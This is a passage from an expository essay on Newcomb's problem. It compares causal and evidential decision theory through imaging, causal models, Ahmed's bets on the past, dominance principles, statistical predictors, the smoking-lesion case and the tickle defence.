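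Skyrms's quantity, often called the *K-expectation*, has the same form. His K's specify the factors outside the agent's influence that are causally relevant to the results of her act, such as whether the box is full or whether the smoker has the gene. He avoided unanalysed counterfactuals because he thought subjunctive conditionals too ambiguous. Gallow proves that Lewis's and Skyrms's versions give the same utilities if three conditions hold: each set of hypotheses, together with the act, fixes the chances; one set is a finer division of the other; and the agent's credences follow those chances.

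James Joyce, developing work by Jordan Howard Sobel, used *imaging*. An agent who conditionalises on an act discards every world where she does not perform it and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded world to the worlds that might have been actual had she performed the act. The table applies both methods to the earlier example, with a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate and an agent who is equally likely to make either choice.

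| What she does, and what is in the box | Present credence | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", since the choice does not alter the contents. Writing P^A for the credences after imaging on A, and W for a possible world, Joyce's formula is

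U(A) = Σ P^A(W) × D(W).

Imaging easily handles the coin by moving half the probability of a world where nobody tosses it to a world where it lands heads, and half to a world where it lands tails. Joyce also wanted to cover cases with no definite chance. His example was the chance that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist, which he said the facts do not settle.

Gallow shows that all of these formulas agree with Gibbard and Harper's U if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and the outcomes include everything the agent cares about. If there are facts only about the chances of each outcome given each act, Lewis's and Joyce's formulas still agree for agents whose credences follow the chances.

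Lewis's and Sobel's formulas can disagree about an agent with a hunch. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) describes an agent who knows that an act would start a random process with an even chance of a good result, but who feels sure that the result will be good. Suppose her credence in a good result is 0.8, and the act is paying $60 for a chance to win $100. Lewis's formula uses her credences and gives an expected gain of $20, while Sobel's uses the chances and gives an expected loss of $10. Rabinowicz argues that Lewis could not dismiss the hunch as irrational, since Lewis held that decision theory should advise agents based on the beliefs they have.

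Lewis's formula also gives no answer if the agent is absolutely certain that the predictor is infallible. The agent then assigns probability zero to taking both boxes and finding the million, so the value of that outcome is undefined. Lewis replied that a rational agent never becomes that certain of anything.

None of these formulas settles the dispute with Horgan, which is now about which facts lie outside the agent's influence. An agent who thinks that the contents depend on her choice in the relevant sense will put all her credence in "full if I take one box and empty if I take both", and every formula will then rank taking one box higher.

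### Interventions in a causal model

Statisticians answer that question with a causal model. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of other variables and random factors. To find out what would happen if an agent did A, one deletes the equation for her act, sets the act to A, and leaves every other equation alone. The causes of the act keep their actual values, so supposing that she did A never implies that those causes were different.

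In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, background factors and the agent's decision theory affect both the prediction and the act. The act does not affect the prediction, because the act comes later. Setting the act to "both boxes" therefore adds $1,000 and changes nothing else. The model makes explicit the two-boxer's assumption that the act does not affect the prediction, but it gives no new argument for that assumption, since Sjölander built it in by leaving out the arrow from act to prediction.

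He then considers a different intervention. A policy-maker who could decide which theory everyone follows would want to know which one makes people richest. Since the predictor may respond to a person's theory, changing the theory can change the prediction. Sjölander assumes that people's models are correct, that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential decision theorists to take one box, and that theories with the same recommendation lead to the same predictions. Let Δ be the amount by which following causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The causal theory then does better on average only if

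Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

The threshold is the same as for the two counterfactuals at the start, because in each case a change in the probability of the million has to outweigh a guaranteed $1,000. But the interventions differ, because a woman standing in front of the boxes is choosing an act. Whether she should choose as if she were setting a policy is a separate question.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

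The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases in which holding the past fixed seems to lead to clearly bad decisions. In one that Kment discusses, an agent is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either act is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together necessitate that she keeps it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
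|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| She keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

She cannot influence yesterday or the actual laws, so on Lewis's reading P would have the same truth value whatever she did. If p is her credence in P, U is 11p − 1 for raising her arm and 11p − 10 for keeping it down, so the theory recommends raising it. But she is certain that P is true if and only if she keeps her arm down, so she knows that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she keeps it down.

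In another case, she is confident that a deterministic principle L is a law of nature. She can assert L or deny it, and she cares only about being right. Suppose she asserts L and it is true. L and yesterday's state together fix what she does, so if she had denied L with that state unchanged, L would have been false and her denial true. So whenever asserting L would be right, denying it would be right too. Denying L therefore has at least as high a U as asserting it, however strong her evidence for L.

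One response is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly. This gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases, but Kment describes a third bet, with the same payoffs as the first, on the proposition that the laws, whatever they would be, together with yesterday's *actual* state, necessitate that she keeps her arm down. If the laws stay fixed, so does the truth of this proposition, and the theory again recommends raising her arm. Kment reports that Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson, who have proposed their own response to Ahmed, also describe a counterexample to holding the laws fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, thinks it is a mistake to choose between the laws and the past. If we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the agent's choice, it seems that no law would have been broken and that the universe would have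 begun in the same way.

Kment changes the decision theory instead. He thinks an agent should evaluate each act by what happens in possible worlds where she performs it and every fact her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. One such fact is that keeping her arm down guarantees P. She should also assume that the act is compatible with these facts. She should therefore use V supposing that such facts determine her act, use U supposing that they do not, and take a weighted average of the two.

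This handles Ahmed's cases, but it can favour one-boxing, which is a problem for two-boxers. Suppose the weight on V is the agent's credence d that the past and the laws determine her choice, and that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate either way. One-boxing's V is $979,000 higher than two-boxing's and its U is $1,000 lower, so one-boxing comes out ahead overall when d is above about 0.001. Kment accepts that his view departs from orthodox causal decision theory in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he rejects the dominance principle behind the orthodox answer.

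A two-boxer can refuse to raise her arm in Ahmed's first bet and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the bet, she is certain that she will neither win $10 nor lose $10, so those two results are irrelevant to her. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, all four results remain possible. This defence is much weaker if she is certain that the predictor is infallible, since she then knows that she will get neither $1,001,000 nor nothing.

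### Causes or counterfactuals

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory based on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replied that such a theory is a version of causal decision theory, and that even Skyrms accepted a counterfactual formulation of his own theory.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the other one and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Your throw would cause the window to break, yet you have no reason to throw. Gallow agrees, and distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. You would cause the window to break without influencing whether it breaks, and he takes causal decision theory to be about influence.

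Hedden also objects that causal decision theory ignores the value of an act done for its own sake, since going for a walk does not cause itself. Gallow answers that the outcomes in the formula include the act itself. Suppose you value a walk at 2 and cake at dinner at 2, and you have a 50% chance of cake whether or not you walk. Then walking has a U of 3 and sitting at home has a U of 1.

In Hedden's last case, which resembles Ahmed's, you choose between two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws, whatever they are, entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false, while bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Hedden thinks causal decision theory must forbid A, because B pays $9 more whether or not Q is true. Gallow denies that B dominates, because you cannot take B while Q is true. If the past varies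 with your choice, you should take A. If the past stays fixed and your credence that you will take A is a, then U(A) = 11a − 10 and U(B) = −1, so A is better only when a is above 9/11. Hedden's theory gives the same advice as Lewis's as long as both use the same counterfactuals.

The two theories could still give different recommendations if English counterfactuals backtrack in such cases and counterfactuals that track causal influence do not. In Newcomb's problem, a theory based on English counterfactuals would then recommend taking one box, and a theory based on causal influence would recommend taking both.

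## The argument for taking both boxes

One can argue for two-boxing without first accepting any formula for expected utility. The argument has four premises:

1. The contents of the opaque box are fixed before the agent chooses.
2. Her choice does not affect them.
3. Whatever the contents are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.
4. If one act is better than another in every state, and the agent cannot influence which state obtains, she should choose the better act.

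It follows that she should take both boxes. The predictor's accuracy appears nowhere in the argument.

### The premises about the boxes

The first premise is part of the story, but a careless telling can undermine it. The statistician Radford Neal describes a set-up that protects it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). The predictor examines a participant in one room and then fills the boxes. The participant then enters another room, where she can think for as long as she likes. The order matters because anything she thought before the prediction might influence it. Neal dismisses a proposal to predict choices from brain signals that come 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, since half a second leaves no time to deliberate.

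Someone could grant the first premise and deny the second by arguing that the choice begins before the prediction. Neal discusses two such proposals. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that the decision predates the prediction even if the participant has never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already had. Viger and colleagues (2019) treat the final choice as the end of a process that began before the prediction. If either is right, something that deserves to be called her choice did influence the contents. Neal replies that people do reconsider and sometimes reach a quite different conclusion. This seems a good defence of the premise if the choice is the act of reaching for the boxes, but it leaves open whether that act is what a theory of rational choice should evaluate.

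The third premise is arithmetic, but some one-boxers think it is irrelevant when the predictor is certain to be right. They argue that the agent will then get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, so she has no reason to care about an outcome of $1,001,000 that will never occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Howard Sobel, replies that an agent who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. This is true if the contents would have been the same, so the reply depends on the non-backtracking reading of the counterfactual. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his discussion because he doubts that a participant could ever be certain of facing one.

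### Two sure-thing principles

The fourth premise is a version of Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you would prefer one act to another whichever state obtained, you should prefer it when you don't know which state obtains. The example of the student who decided not to study shows that the principle needs a restriction. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* builds the restriction into the table by requiring that the states be independent of the acts. *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982), a survey of thirty years of attacks and defences, also finds the principle acceptable only if suitably qualified.

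But there are two kinds of independence, and Gibbard and Harper gave a separate principle for each. Suppose act A has a better outcome than act B in every state.

- The *probabilistic principle* tells the agent to prefer A if every state S has the same probability given either act, so that P(S | A) = P(S | B).
- The *causal principle* tells her to prefer A if every state S is causally independent of the choice, so that A □→ S is true exactly when B □→ S is true.

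V obeys the probabilistic principle. When the conditional probabilities are the same for both acts, V applies the same weights to the outcomes in both rows, so the dominant act has the higher V. U obeys the causal principle for the same reason. Evidential and causal decision theorists can therefore both claim to respect dominance.

The two-boxer needs the causal principle because the probabilistic principle doesn't apply to these states unless r is exactly 0.5. The probability that the opaque box is full is r if the agent takes one box and 1 − r if she takes both.

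An invented case suggests that the causal principle is also the better of the two. A student is deciding whether to hire a tutor. Passing the exam is worth 100 to him, and the tutor costs 10. A tutor raises anyone's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, but weak students are more likely to hire one.

| | Chance of passing with a tutor | Chance of passing without |
|---|---|---|
| Weak students | 30% | 10% |
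| Strong students | 90% | 70% |
| Share who are weak | two thirds | one third |
| Overall pass rate | 50% | 50% |

The student has no idea whether he is weak or strong, and he takes these proportions to apply to him. Passing is then probabilistically independent of hiring a tutor, and doing without one saves him 10 whether he passes or fails. The probabilistic principle tells him to save his money. But whether he is weak or strong, the tutor would add 20 points to his chance of passing, which is worth 20 to him and costs 10. The causal principle applies to the states "weak" and "strong", which he cannot influence, and it tells him to hire the tutor. This is surely better advice. (An evidentialist can reply that a real student has some idea of how weak he is, and that V would also favour the tutor once he knew.)

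The causal principle has critics too. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells attacked a principle of causal dominance in 2019. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* examines a related principle, which applies when a proposition E is causally independent of the choice. If two acts are equally rational if E is false, then one is at least as rational as the other overall exactly when it is at least as rational if E is true. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies this principle. Gallow argues that, with some minimal further assumptions, the principle leads to instability, in which choosing an act gives the agent a reason to choose something else. This instability doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes remains $1,000 better however sure the agent is that she will do so. Still, a two-boxer who gives up the general principle to avoid instability elsewhere will need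 a narrower one that covers Newcomb's problem.

### Dividing the states by whether the prediction is right

Neither principle gives an answer when the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". These states are probabilistically independent of the acts, but neither act dominates in the redrawn table.

The states in the redrawn table are not causally independent of the choice either, as Nozick's objection to the table showed. The column headed "right" compares one-boxing when the box is full with two-boxing when the box is empty, but nobody facing the boxes can choose between those two outcomes.

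The redrawn table doesn't change U, provided the agent uses the right probabilities. Let m be her credence that the box is full. If she took one box, the prediction would be right exactly if the box is full, which has probability m. If she took both, it would be right exactly if the box is empty, which has probability 1 − m. So

U(one box) = m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $0 = $1,000,000 × m

U(both boxes) = (1 − m) × $1,000 + m × $1,001,000 = $1,000,000 × m + $1,000.

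Two-boxing is still $1,000 better. An agent who instead uses r as the probability of a right prediction in both rows has calculated V, so the redrawn table supports one-boxing only if she should maximise V, which is what the two sides disagree about. The two-boxer needs dominance in only one table, provided the agent cannot influence its states. The table with the states "full" and "empty" meets that condition.

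### The friend who can see into the box

Nozick made the argument more vivid by imagining a friend who sits on the other side of the boxes. The back of the opaque box is open, so the friend can see whether the million is there, but he may not speak. Whether or not he sees the million, he wants you to take both boxes. You know this without hearing from him, and he knows more than you do and wants you to do well. The argument concludes that you should therefore follow the advice he would give.

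The evidentialist answers that you don't have the friend's information. He has already seen what is in the box and learns nothing more about it from your choice, so V favours taking both boxes when calculated with his credences, but it favours taking only one when calculated with yours.

Ahmed gave this reply to a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, which Neal discusses. Pollock imagined that the predictor relies on a gene that inclines people towards one box or two, so a genetic test would tell you what is in the opaque box. He thought you should take both boxes after either result, and so should take both without being tested. Ahmed objects that you face a different problem before the test, because your act is still a sign of what is in the box. Assuming this difference is irrelevant would beg the question against evidential decision theory.

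I think Ahmed is right that the inference is not neutral. Even the friend's hopes change in this way. Before he looks in the opaque box, he should hope that the chooser takes one box, because that would be a sign that she is about to be rich. After he looks, he hopes she takes both, whatever he has seen. That is not irrational, but he is only watching. The same reversal is much stranger in the person who has to choose. She knows she would take both boxes if she learned what was in the opaque one, whatever it was, yet she takes one because she hasn't learned it.

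The reversal can also be expensive for an evidentialist. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten and the friend offers to tell her for free what he sees. One-boxing without listening has a V of $900,000. If she listens, she will take both boxes. If the predictor is equally good at foreseeing that, the box has only a 10 per cent chance of being full, and the V of listening is $101,000. An evidentialist should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the friend's silence. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes with or without the information, so she has no reason to pay.

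In Neal's version of Pollock's case, the test costs $500, and you happen to get the chance to take it after the prediction is made. Neal thinks it would be silly to pay, since you would take both boxes after either result and could do so now. An evidentialist's choice depends on what paying indicates. If paying is as good a sign of the million as one-boxing is, she pays, because paying and then taking both boxes has a V of 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 − $500 = $900,500.

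Michael Nielsen argued in 2024 for a general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as showing that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. The usual reason for welcoming free information is that you can still do whatever you would have done without it, and some results may let you do better. If each result is equally likely whether or not you look, you cannot expect to lose by looking. This reasoning fails for the evidentialist because, on her view, the probability that the friend will see a million changes with her decision to listen. She can reply that it is sensible to avoid information when getting it would be a bad sign. But people accept the value of free information independently of Newcomb's problem, so having to reject it is a real disadvantage of her view.

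### What each act is actually worth

The friend also knows exactly what each act is worth, because he can see which column of the original payoff table applies. Andrew Bacon (2022) calls this the *actual value* of an act, roughly the good outcomes you would in fact get by performing it. According to the encyclopedia, Bacon holds that the expectation of actual value is the basic quantity that should guide action, and shows that only causal decision theory maximises it.

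In Newcomb's problem, the expected actual value of each act is its U. We can see how V differs by requiring the average worth of one-boxing to equal its V for any predictor accuracy and any probability that the agent takes one box. We then ask what one-boxing would have to be worth in each possible situation to meet that requirement.

| What she does, and what is in the opaque box | Actual value of one-boxing | Value needed to obtain V |
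|---|---|---|
| One box, full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box, empty | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes, full | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes, empty | $0 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the V of one-boxing includes a million dollars that is not in the box. That would be correct on Horgan's backtracking reading, because the million would have been there if the agent had taken one box. An evidentialist who rejects that reading has to deny that we should choose acts by what we expect them to actually be worth. Bacon's argument challenges this evidentialist but not Horgan, who can accept the principle and still take one box.

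### A predictor who uses statistics

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people rarely picture how the predictor works. Ahmed called the problem science fiction. Neal replies that ordinary statistics could make predictions accurate enough for V to favour one-boxing, since this only requires an accuracy just above one half.

His predictor sorts people into categories by features such as education, birthplace and brain volume, and bases his forecasts on the proportion of one-boxers in each category. In one example, 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each group, he is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. He can make both rates about 77 per cent by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller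 group and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one.

To collect the data, the predictor would have to deceive some people. Answers to a hypothetical question may not match what people would do with real money, so he first has to convince a sample of people that he already has a certain accuracy. If their choices don't allow him to achieve it, he claims a lower figure to new people, and repeats this until he can achieve the accuracy he claims. He can then truthfully tell later participants how accurate he is.

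An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) gives some idea of how well people's choices in Newcomb's problem can be predicted. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65 per cent took one box. The program did not exist, but the researchers later found that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal notes that this is probably an overestimate, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

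It is harder to ensure that the accuracy applies to the participant given what she knows about herself. Viger and colleagues describe a game show in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she is a philosophy student. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out that her box is empty, and her choice is no further evidence. Neal shows that Newcomb's problem still arises if she doesn't know her category, or if nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another. In other cases, the accuracy she should expect for herself differs from the overall accuracy. If the overall accuracy is 0.7 and two categories contain 80 and 20 per cent of people, a participant who knows her category but nothing about how people in either one choose should expect an accuracy of about 0.72 if she is in the larger category and 0.63 if she is in the smaller.

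Real participants also know a great deal about themselves that the predictor does not. Neal concedes that only an experiment could show whether a valid Newcomb problem can be set up this way, but he thinks it is enough that we can easily imagine one.

Neal then asks why the choice and the prediction are correlated. In his example, a town was settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor may be using church membership, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew exactly how this information linked your choice to the prediction, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the links are, you should also take both when you don't know them.

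This is the sure-thing principle again, and Ahmed's reply to Pollock applies to it. Neal's detail makes the common causes easier to imagine, but it does not show that an agent who doesn't know them should choose as if she did. Neal suspects that uncertainty leads people into "quasi-magical thinking", a term he takes from Shafir and Tversky. They found that some people cooperate with another player when they don't know his choice, but would not cooperate if they knew it, whichever choice he had made. An evidentialist would expect that pattern too, because people's own choices are evidence about the other player's choice only while they don't know it.

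### The impersonal problem

In Neal's other case, the predictor finds out whether most people in a population would take one box or both, instead of predicting each person's choice. He puts a million in everyone's opaque box if most would take one, and leaves every opaque box empty if most would take both. Participants know the size of the majority, R, but not whether it would take one box or both.

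Suppose R is 0.8, and you think at first that the majority is equally likely to go either way. You also regard yourself as typical, so you have an 80 per cent chance of choosing as the majority does. If you take one box, your credence that most people do so becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes, your credence that the opaque box is empty is 0.8. V is therefore $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both, as with a personal predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time. U is still $1,000 higher for taking both.

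Here everyone in the population faces the same contents. Whether the boxes are full or empty, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal takes this to show that two-boxing is plainly right, and he hopes readers will apply the same judgement to the standard problem.

This argument is strong against evidential decision theory, which cannot treat the two problems differently when the conditional probabilities and payoffs are the same. It is weaker against someone whose reason for taking one box in the standard problem is that one-boxers there usually leave with a million and two-boxers usually don't. She can take both boxes in the impersonal problem, where one-boxers have no such record, and still take one when the predictor has studied her.

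### From weak predictors to strong ones

Nozick, a two-boxer, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. He thought the puzzle depended on the prediction being almost certain to be correct. Neal doubts this and expects many people would take one box even at 60 per cent.

If Nozick is right about people's intuitions, people take both boxes when the predictor is 60 per cent reliable but switch to one box at 99 per cent. An evidentialist has to say that taking both at 60 per cent is an expensive mistake, since V is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. A causal decision theorist has to say that people who switch at 99 per cent are responding to something irrelevant.

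Part of the change may come from people doubting that the predictor's accuracy applies to them. Neal points out that when a predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, you can suspect that you are in the unusual 10 per cent. It is much harder to believe that you are in an unusual 0.01 per cent. Someone who takes both boxes with a weak predictor may therefore be rejecting the stated probabilities, in which case her choice tells us little about whether she accepts the causal principle.

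None of the premises in the argument for two-boxing is about the predictor's accuracy, so the argument applies even to a strong predictor as long as the premises remain true. But the way the predictor achieves that accuracy could make one of them false. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the participant could not then rule out being the simulation, whose choice does affect what goes into the box. In that case, he recommends taking one box on causal grounds.

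## Acts that are symptoms rather than causes

The same conflict between U and V arises when an attractive act and a bad outcome have a common cause, so someone who finds Newcomb's predictor hard to take seriously can see the conflict without one.

Gibbard and Harper used a story about King Solomon, who wants to sleep with another man's wife. (In the Bible, his father David does this.) In AlexMennen's retelling, in the forum post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, kings without charisma often take other men's wives and often lose their thrones to revolts, while charismatic kings rarely do either. Lack of charisma causes both the affairs and the revolts, and the affairs don't cause the revolts. Solomon cares more about his throne than about the woman. Leaving her alone has the higher V, because sending for her would be evidence that he lacks charisma and is likely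 to lose his throne. Sending for her has the higher U, because he wants her and doing so would not make his throne less safe.

The other standard case is "Fisher's smoking gene problem", which *Rational Decision Theory*, a 1983 dissertation, lists among the best-known counterexamples to Jeffrey's theory. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often. Smoking does cause cancer, but in the philosophers' fictional version, the smoker is certain that the gene is responsible and that smoking does no harm. Stalnaker's smoker, by contrast, was unsure which explanation was right.

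Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to her, that cancer costs her 100, and that she will get cancer if and only if she has the gene. Her credence that she has it is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Then

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

V(abstain) = 0 − 0.2 × 100 = −20.

For U, let g be her overall credence that she has the gene. Smoking would not change whether she has it, so

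U(smoke) = 10 − 100 × g

U(abstain) = −100 × g.

Smoking has a U 10 higher than not smoking, whatever g is. This is the same dominance argument as the one for two-boxing, but maximizing V seems worse here than in Newcomb's problem, because the smoker would be giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a sign of a gene she already has or lacks.

Some evidentialists accept the advice. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum essay, argues that evidential reasoning seems to win in the medical version of Solomon's problem as well as in Newcomb's. Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued instead that V, properly calculated, is higher for smoking than for abstaining.

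### The tickle defence

A gene presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If a smoker can notice that desire before she decides, she already has the evidence that she carries the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. This argument is called the *tickle defence*, where the "tickle" is any sign the agent can feel that reveals the underlying cause. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a tickle in the left little finger that you feel exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box.

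In the smoker's case, her craving screens off the act from the gene if

P(gene | craving and she smokes) = P(gene | craving and she abstains).

An invented population of 1,000 smokers and 1,000 abstainers shows how this can be true even though smokers are four times as likely to have the gene.

| Craving | Smokers | Smokers with the gene | Abstainers | Abstainers with the gene | Share with the gene in either group |
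|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 720 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Moderate | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Weak | 100 | 10 | 850 | 85 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% and 20% |

The last row gives the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 used above. But among people whose cravings are equally strong, smokers and abstainers have the gene equally often. The overall correlation arises only because most smokers have strong cravings and most abstainers have weak ones.

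Suppose our smoker notices that her craving is moderate. Her credence that she has the gene is now 0.7 whether she smokes or not:

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.7 × 100 = −60

V(abstain) = 0 − 0.7 × 100 = −70.

Smoking is now better by 10 on V as well as on U. AlexMennen makes the same argument for Solomon, who can infer from the temptation itself that he probably lacks charisma, whether or not he resists it.

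The screening off need not be perfect for V to be higher for smoking. V is higher for abstaining only if smoking raises the probability of the gene by more than 10/100 = 0.1. If some correlation remained after she had noticed her craving, so that the probability of the gene was 0.74 if she smoked and 0.66 if she abstained, V would still be higher for smoking, at −64 against −66.

Not every common cause produces an urge that the agent can feel. Eells therefore proposed a more general sign, a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires, which he called a *metatickle*. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act in a certain way only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this about herself. If she also knows her beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the common cause from her act.

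Jeffrey placed the metatickle at the end of deliberation. An act may be evidence about the world when the agent starts to deliberate, but he held that her final credences and desires determine what she does, so once she knows those, her act gives her no further evidence about the world.

### Agents who do not know their own minds

Lewis conceded that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory should also advise partly rational people. Something other than such a person's beliefs and desires may influence her choice, or she may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are.

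A little ignorance is enough to bring the problem back. Suppose the smoker can tell that her craving is not weak, but can't tell whether it is moderate or strong. In the table, 790 of the 900 smokers with moderate or strong cravings (about 88 per cent) have the gene, as do 115 of the 150 abstainers (about 77 per cent). V is then −77.8 for smoking and −76.7 for abstaining, so abstaining narrowly maximises V. U is still higher for smoking by 10, and she can work that out without knowing anything about her cravings.

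Huttegger answers that every theory of rational choice is hard to follow. Causal decision theory requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relations, which may also be beyond her. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories, as followed by agents who can carry them out. That is reasonable for finding out whether the theories disagree in principle, but it does not help the smoker who is unsure about her craving, and the two theories do differ on what she should do.

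People who discuss the smoking case often differ over what the agent can know. A commenter on the forum post *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* points out that she can check whether she enjoys smoking in only some versions of the case. The tickle defence applies only to those versions.

Even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choice. If she doubts that she chooses by maximising expected utility, her choice can still be news to her. Paul Horwich rejected Eells's argument for this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), Horwich also rejects the causal theory as too complex and arbitrarily biased about time.

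A reader of AlexMennen's post described a version of Solomon's problem that shows what Horwich had in mind. In it, all kings feel the temptation and worry about losing power. Charismatic kings end up finding a reason to hold back, while the others convince themselves that they can go ahead without any extra risk. Solomon can then know exactly what he wants and still learn about his charisma from the conclusion he reaches. Another reader replied that an ideally rational agent could not have a trait that influences his conclusions in this way. That may be true, but this reply again limits the defence to ideal agents.

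### The right answer for the wrong reason

Jordan Howard Sobel thought the defence unsatisfactory even where it leads to the right choice. The smoker's reason for smoking should be that it does her no harm. According to the defence, smoking has the higher V because she has already noticed her craving, so smoking is no further evidence of the gene. If she forgot how strong the craving was, abstaining could have the higher V, although smoking would be just as harmless.

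A committed evidentialist can reply that the advice should depend on the agent's evidence, and so should change when she forgets. Eells also claimed it as an advantage of his approach that the formula for V does not mention causes. But his agent still needs causal beliefs. Unless she accepts a hypothesis about how the gene leads people to smoke, she has no reason to think that her craving screens off the act. The causal information is now in her credences instead of the formula, and the evidentialist can treat it like any other belief.

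Sobel also denied that V and U would always agree. In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), he granted that an ideal agent who attends to her metatickles plausibly never faces a standard Newcomb problem, in which one act dominates. But he argued that ideal V-maximisers and U-maximisers would still act differently in some related problems where neither act dominates, and would hope for different things in some cases where they have no choice to make. He thought the difference in hopes mattered because a good theory of which acts to choose should fit with a good theory of which facts to want.

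### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Eells's early argument left it unclear how an agent acquires her metatickle, and whether it describes her initial or final attitudes. In *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation* (1984), he answered with a model in which her credences change step by step as she deliberates. As Sobel describes the process in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), the agent notices her inclination, treats it as evidence, finds that her inclination has changed, and continues until nothing changes. Eells maintained that by then her acts would no longer be evidence about anything she believed they could not cause. Sobel was willing to grant this for the sake of argument, but he denied that the process would always settle on the right act.

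Skyrms had already found a way for such a process to go wrong in Newcomb's problem. With M again as the state in which the million is there, let the *gap* be P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes). Then

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × gap − $1,000,

so V favours one-boxing whenever the gap is above 0.001.

Skyrms assumed that the agent becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher V, and that the difference in V between the acts shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about what she will do. The second assumption expresses Eells's idea that her attitudes eventually screen off her act. Once she has almost settled on one box, for example, taking both would be a slip, which may reveal very little about what the predictor saw in her.

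Suppose, for example, that the gap is 3.92 × x × (1 − x), where x is her credence that she will take both boxes. If she starts undecided, with x = 0.5, the gap is 0.98, as it is with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. The V of one-boxing is then $979,000 higher, so she becomes more confident that she will take one box. The gap shrinks as x falls, and when x reaches about 0.00026, the gap is 0.001. The two acts then have the same V, and her deliberation stops. If x fell any further, two-boxing would have the higher V and x would rise again.

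She is left 99.97 per cent sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". On this formula she becomes certain of two-boxing only if she started out more than about 99.97 per cent sure of it. The two acts have equal V at the point where she gets stuck, so evidential decision theory arguably permits either. Causal decision theory permits only two-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

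Eells replied by giving the agent a sense of urgency, which makes her avoid indecision late in her deliberation. Huttegger objects that a tendency to hurry or delay is not part of evidential decision theory, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead the agent to take both boxes rather than one.

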